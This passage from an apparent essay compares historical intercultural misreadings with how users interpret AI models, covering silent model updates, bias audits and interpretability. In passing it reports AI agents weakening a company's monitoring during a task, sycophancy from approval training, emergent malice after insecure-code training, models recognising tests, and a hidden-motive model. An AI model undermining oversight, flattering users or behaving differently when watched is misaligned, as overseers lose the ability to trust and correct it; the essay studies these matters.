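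Arrangements did not end sooner when the two sides' understandings diverged more often. Around the Great Lakes, killings repeatedly exposed the difference, but the alliance survived because people knew how to settle them. Menelik's letters exposed the difference in the Treaty of Wuchale once, and the two governments had no accepted way to deal with it.

Central Mexico is the clearest example of gradual change, and tribute there did not depend on the misunderstanding. Discovering a misunderstanding slowly can still lead to conflict, as it did in New Zealand, where the Crown wanted the authority that Māori thought they had kept.

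In the failures at Wuchale and Osaka, a few negotiators controlled what each ruler heard, and the rulers wanted incompatible things. The war of 1763 does not fit this pattern, because Johnson warned Amherst openly. In all three wars, one side thought it could get its way without the other's consent. That is true of most wars, so it explains more about why people fight than about the effects of misunderstandings.

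### How long a misreading survives and what its exposure costs

A misreading lasts as long as the two sides' readings rarely differ in ways anyone can see. How much harm its exposure does depends on what people have staked on it by then. The Spanish misread Nahua towns for over a century, and the end of that misreading seems to have done little harm. The difference between the two versions of the Treaty of Wuchale stayed hidden for only fifteen months, but by then Italy had staked its prestige on Article 17.

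The longer a misunderstanding lasts, the more people often have at stake, as in New Zealand, because they build careers, laws and property titles on what they believe. A misreading can also do most of its harm before anyone exposes it, as happened in Tivland.

The same distinction applies to AI. A company that uses a model to draft letters can lose just an afternoon's work when it discovers that it was wrong about the model. If it has dismissed the people who could do the work without the model, the same mistake could harm it far more, even if it formed the belief recently.

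### Few cases, hindsight and lost records

Eight cases cannot establish much, because seven features with only two values each would allow 128 combinations, and historians chose these cases because they were interesting. The best way to address this is to compare situations that differ in fewer ways. The Great Lakes peoples kept many of their customs after 1760, but one partner stopped giving presents. Bourgmont's short-lived peace on the Plains used the customs of the Great Lakes alliance without its posts and missions. Other things changed too (in 1760, for instance, the French had just lost a war), but these comparisons are still more informative than counting the rows.

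Hindsight is harder to remove. Someone who knows that Adwa followed the Treaty of Wuchale will read Article 17 as the start of a war, but might have treated its two differing texts as a curiosity if Italy had backed down. Historians can limit this by relying on what people wrote before they knew the outcome. Salimbeni explained in October 1890, before Adwa, how the two texts came to differ, and Johnson warned Amherst before the forts fell. But archives also contain warnings about disasters that never happened, and few people look for those.

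The record also omits misunderstandings that nobody discovered. White suspects that "creative misunderstanding may be the most common basis of human actions", and most of it would leave no trace. Suppose that one misunderstanding in ten ends in open conflict, and that historians find all of those but only one in twenty of the others. About 69 percent of the known cases would then have ended in open conflict, and misunderstandings would seem more dangerous and much rarer than they are.

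The known historical cases are biased towards misunderstandings that ended badly, though Lockhart's work is a partial exception. He read Nahuatl papers centuries later and found a misunderstanding that had caused no crisis, which he could do because the Nahuas wrote so much down. AI incident reports have a similar bias, but developers often keep logs of ordinary use, so researchers can also look for misreadings that caused no crisis.

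### Whether there is anyone to misread

The historical cases all involved people on both sides. Writers on AI disagree about how much a language model resembles a human partner.

Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, recommends anthropology as a guide for AI developers partly because of its mistakes. Anthropologists developed many of their concepts while serving colonial governments, mistook one culture's logic for a universal one, and then took much of a century to work out what had gone wrong. In Schmer-Galunder's view, people trying to align AI with human values are now roughly where anthropologists were in 1920. They infer values from behaviour, which is like recording that an eyelid closed without asking whether it was a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink.

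Schmer-Galunder also compares AI users to the Melanesian islanders who are said to have built bamboo control towers after the Second World War so that cargo planes would come back. Much of that story comes from outsiders, so it deserves the caution that Obeyesekere urged about Cook's divinity. The point about inferring values is stronger, because OpenAI made that kind of mistake when it rewarded GPT-4o for thumbs-up ratings. Anthropology's main method, sharing people's daily lives for what can be a year or more, is harder to transfer because a language model has no daily life.

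In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. They think it is a mistake to look for a partner in the model at all. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, calls language models a new form of information retrieval.

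If they are right, only the user can misunderstand, but the user can still rely on a false reading. Their example is the 2008 financial crisis. Central banks misread the economy without thinking of it as a mind, because they had reduced it to a few key variables that looked stable while trouble built up in the housing market.

Farrell and colleagues also expect models to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or are new. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which develops the argument, adds that a model may give no sign when this happens. Diverging cases are often rare or new, so this view predicts fairly well where misreadings would cause trouble. Its comparison with library catalogues has held up less well. In 2026, OpenAI's agents weakened a company's monitoring while finishing a job, which a catalogue would not do.

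Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that language models have no common ground with their users. In Worden's view, a model has only patterns of words, learned from people who did have common ground, and users instinctively supply the rest. This would be an extreme working misunderstanding, in which only the users understand anything.

Worden argues for this but does not measure it. One of his examples, that a language model cannot finish a game of chess by the rules, is out of date. A model that keeps track of a user's project for hours serves at least some of the purposes of common ground, whatever happens inside it. Worden's argument works better as an explanation of why users rarely check, since people who fill in the missing half of a conversation will not notice that it was missing.

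The opposite view is that human habits of interpretation suit these systems rather well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns from human text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, people can predict the system by asking what sort of character would behave as it does.

The best evidence for the idea that training teaches a model what kind of character it is playing comes from an experiment with insecure code. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the researchers used the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code. The idea would explain the difference, since writing insecure code suggests malice only when nobody asked for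 it.

Unlike the Ottawas whom French officers dealt with on the Great Lakes, AI models learned to talk from the writing of the people who now interpret them. This should make many human-style readings of AI more accurate than the officers' readings of the Ottawas. But it also means that a model can use a familiar human phrase when what the phrase normally indicates is absent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has written about "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending business promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. Those cases are easy to spot, but it is harder to tell when a remark about having double-checked some work is equally empty. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant character accounts for what a system does.

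Other researchers think that models may use concepts that people lack. Hewitt and colleagues cite an experiment with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Researchers extracted ideas from it that were new to human players and successfully taught them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world title. AlphaZero did not learn from human games, however, so the experiment is weak evidence about systems trained on human text. It may become more relevant as developers train language models on tasks that a program can check, because that training rewards any method that passes the check.

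In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest that some of a model's distinctions may have no adequate human counterpart. Researchers could locate the pattern behind such a distinction, switch it on and off and measure its effects without being able to say what it meant. Part of their argument is mathematical. An idealised, continuous internal state has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, because the descriptions can be put in a numbered list and the properties cannot. The same is true of a pendulum's idealised state, so the argument does not show that a trained model uses any of the indescribable properties. Pierucci and colleagues leave that question to experiment.

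These positions conflict less than they seem to. *AI as Social Technology* accepts that some of a model's internal patterns may match no human concept, and a model could use such patterns to produce a very human character. For someone who relies on AI, it matters more which reading correctly predicts the system's behaviour when the predictions differ, and that may vary by task.

### Mutual need, approval and the middle ground

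Training a model for human approval rewards answers that fit what users seem to value. This resembles how the French and the Algonquians appealed to what each thought the other valued. But the Algonquians objected when the French ignored their interests, and both sides learned from these objections where their interpretations differed. If training makes a model more agreeable, it will object less, so its users will encounter fewer arguments that could show them they are wrong.

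In a middle ground, both sides also change. *What Do You Mean?* (Habibi, Ha and colleagues, 2025) studied how 36 people worked out the meaning of words with a chatbot. In one task, the chatbot first linked a "good activity" for a visiting friend with something thrilling, then mentioned that the friend loved baking and could take a class. Participants shifted their definitions in response. This shows that the chatbot influenced them, but not that a middle ground formed. Learning that a friend likes baking is a good reason to change a plan, and only the participants could adapt, because the researchers had written the chatbot's lines in advance.

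People may also hold two readings at once. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) uses the term *relational dissonance* for the gap between how people describe an AI system and how they treat it. Someone might call a chatbot a tool but treat it as a colleague. A survey would then miss the belief they act on, much as a policy meeting in Malawi did.

The mutual need in these arrangements is mostly between users, who want work done, and developers, who want customers. This need should help the arrangements last, as it did in Mexico. It also gives neither side much reason to find out whether users understand the model, as long as the work is good enough.

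### Developers as go-betweens

Developers are in a position much like that of the notaries, missionaries and negotiators in the historical cases. They describe the model to its users and usually know more about it than anyone else. Unlike an interpreter, they also made one of the parties, the model, and can change it.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine companies publish about the models they sell access to. Seven of the nine publish safety measurements, but none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one it measured. Six have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that limit competitive use in ways that could discourage outside tests. Customers therefore learn about the models mostly from the companies that sell them, somewhat as British officials learned about the Tiv from the chiefs and clerks.

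Comparing developers with Antonelli or Konishi would be unfair, because those men hid terms they knew one side or the other would reject, whereas the gaps Abraham and Bucknall found may come from habit or the cost of record-keeping. Developers also lose customers and reputation when a model misbehaves, so they have more reason than a Tiv court member to find errors early. It is less certain that they have a reason to publish those errors.

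### One model for millions of people

Dulhut's mistakes affected one region, and another commander might not have made them. When a company serves one model to millions of people, a misreading that comes naturally to one user probably comes naturally to many others. Their agreement may look like independent confirmation, but they have all watched the same model in the same routine situations.

Moving to another company's model may not help. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how models from five providers decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in their names and universities. In all 16 rounds of tests, founders from elite universities received more money. In the latest round, which tested six models on six business pitches, the preference appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations. An investor who checked one model's advice against another's would usually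 have found that they agreed, and might have taken this for good judgement.

Large numbers of users also make rare cases easier to find. Suppose two readings diverge once in a million uses. Someone who uses the model twenty times a day would wait about 137 years for such a case, but a hundred million such users would produce 2,000 a day. Somebody still has to recognise a case and report it, as users did with GPT-4o's flattery. Once a developer finds a fault, it can change the model for everybody at once, while no governor could change a custom that way.

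### A partner that changes overnight

That power to correct also means that what a user has learned about a model can go out of date without warning. The nearest historical parallel is the British takeover of the French posts in 1760, but the Ottawas could see that the new garrison was British. An AI model can change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall found that "deepseek-chat", a name DeepSeek has used since May 2024, has referred to several successive versions.

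Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and returned to them a year later. Their providers had retired two and withdrawn another from the service Facchini used. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. New York City accepts an audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, but none of the providers promised a full year's notice of changes.

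Facchini argues that the bias belongs to a whole class of models and persists, while evidence about any one model goes out of date. A user's general interpretation may likewise stay accurate for longer than a specific one. After a year, it was still true that "these models tend to favour famous universities", but an estimate of how much a particular model favoured them was out of date.

Larger changes can happen faster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But some differences between two tests are noise. In a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one model changed its answer 2.8 percent of the time when the same version was asked again,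 and the other did so 7.0 percent of the time.

Even a dated model name may not guarantee that the model has stayed the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect that GPT-4o showed in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of eight in June, although the procedure and the dated name were the same. The researchers conclude that OpenAI had silently updated the model. That is plausible, but a result of exactly zero in every run could also come from a fault in the test, and outsiders cannot check which it was.

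Users who know about a change can respond to it. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and found signs that a new model may prompt people to start exploring again. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that some users complained that their work learning GPT-4o's quirks had gone to waste. OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

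These users noticed the change immediately but may have misjudged what it was. Many called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which set out to measure such claims, disputes this in its title. The students in Weber and Camerer's merged firms made a similar mistake when they partly blamed the newcomer.

### Repeating events and looking inside

Historians cannot find out whether Cook would have lived if he had left the king alone, but a researcher can give a model the same task a hundred times, change one word and compare the results. As long as the model stays the same, this removes much of the hindsight problem, because the researcher can write down what each interpretation predicts before running the test.

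Worden doubts that such tests show much. Worden's example is a calculator that looks up every multiplication in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 entries are right. Worden thinks a neural network is in the same position, because the only full theory of it is a list of billions of numbers. But a less complete theory can also be useful. Anthropic's account of how Claude added 36 and 59 fits in a paragraph and predicts what kinds of mistakes to expect. People also judge surgeons by a limited number of operations, without a theory of every cell in the surgeon's brain. The calculator example still shows why a tester should vary the cases widely and try to explain the results.

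A more serious difficulty is that a model may process a test differently from real work. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looked for this with a method that describes a model's internal activations in sentences. The method is trained to produce sentences from which another copy of the model can rebuild the activation. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the sentences indicated 16 percent of the time that Claude was treating the situation as a test, although its written reasoning never mentioned this. The figure was 26 percent on a well-known set of coding problems and under 1 percent in real conversations.

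An owner who stages a diverging case may therefore learn how an agent behaves when it detects the staging. A researcher studying the shaman in Iquitos who changed his behaviour to suit visitors would have faced a similar problem, and could not have examined his thoughts. But the figures do not show that Claude behaved differently because of what it detected, and the sentences can be wrong. Anthropic found some that described details that were not in the conversation, and it tries to confirm important findings by other methods.

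In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an AI investigator to find it. The investigator succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with these sentences and in under 3 percent without them.

Most users cannot look inside a model, because the companies that serve the leading models do not release the weights. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) tested giving users a partial view, through a chat window that showed after each message which of the model's internal traits had changed most. People who run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers can inspect it directly. They can also keep the same copy for years, so a test they run today will still describe the model they use next year.
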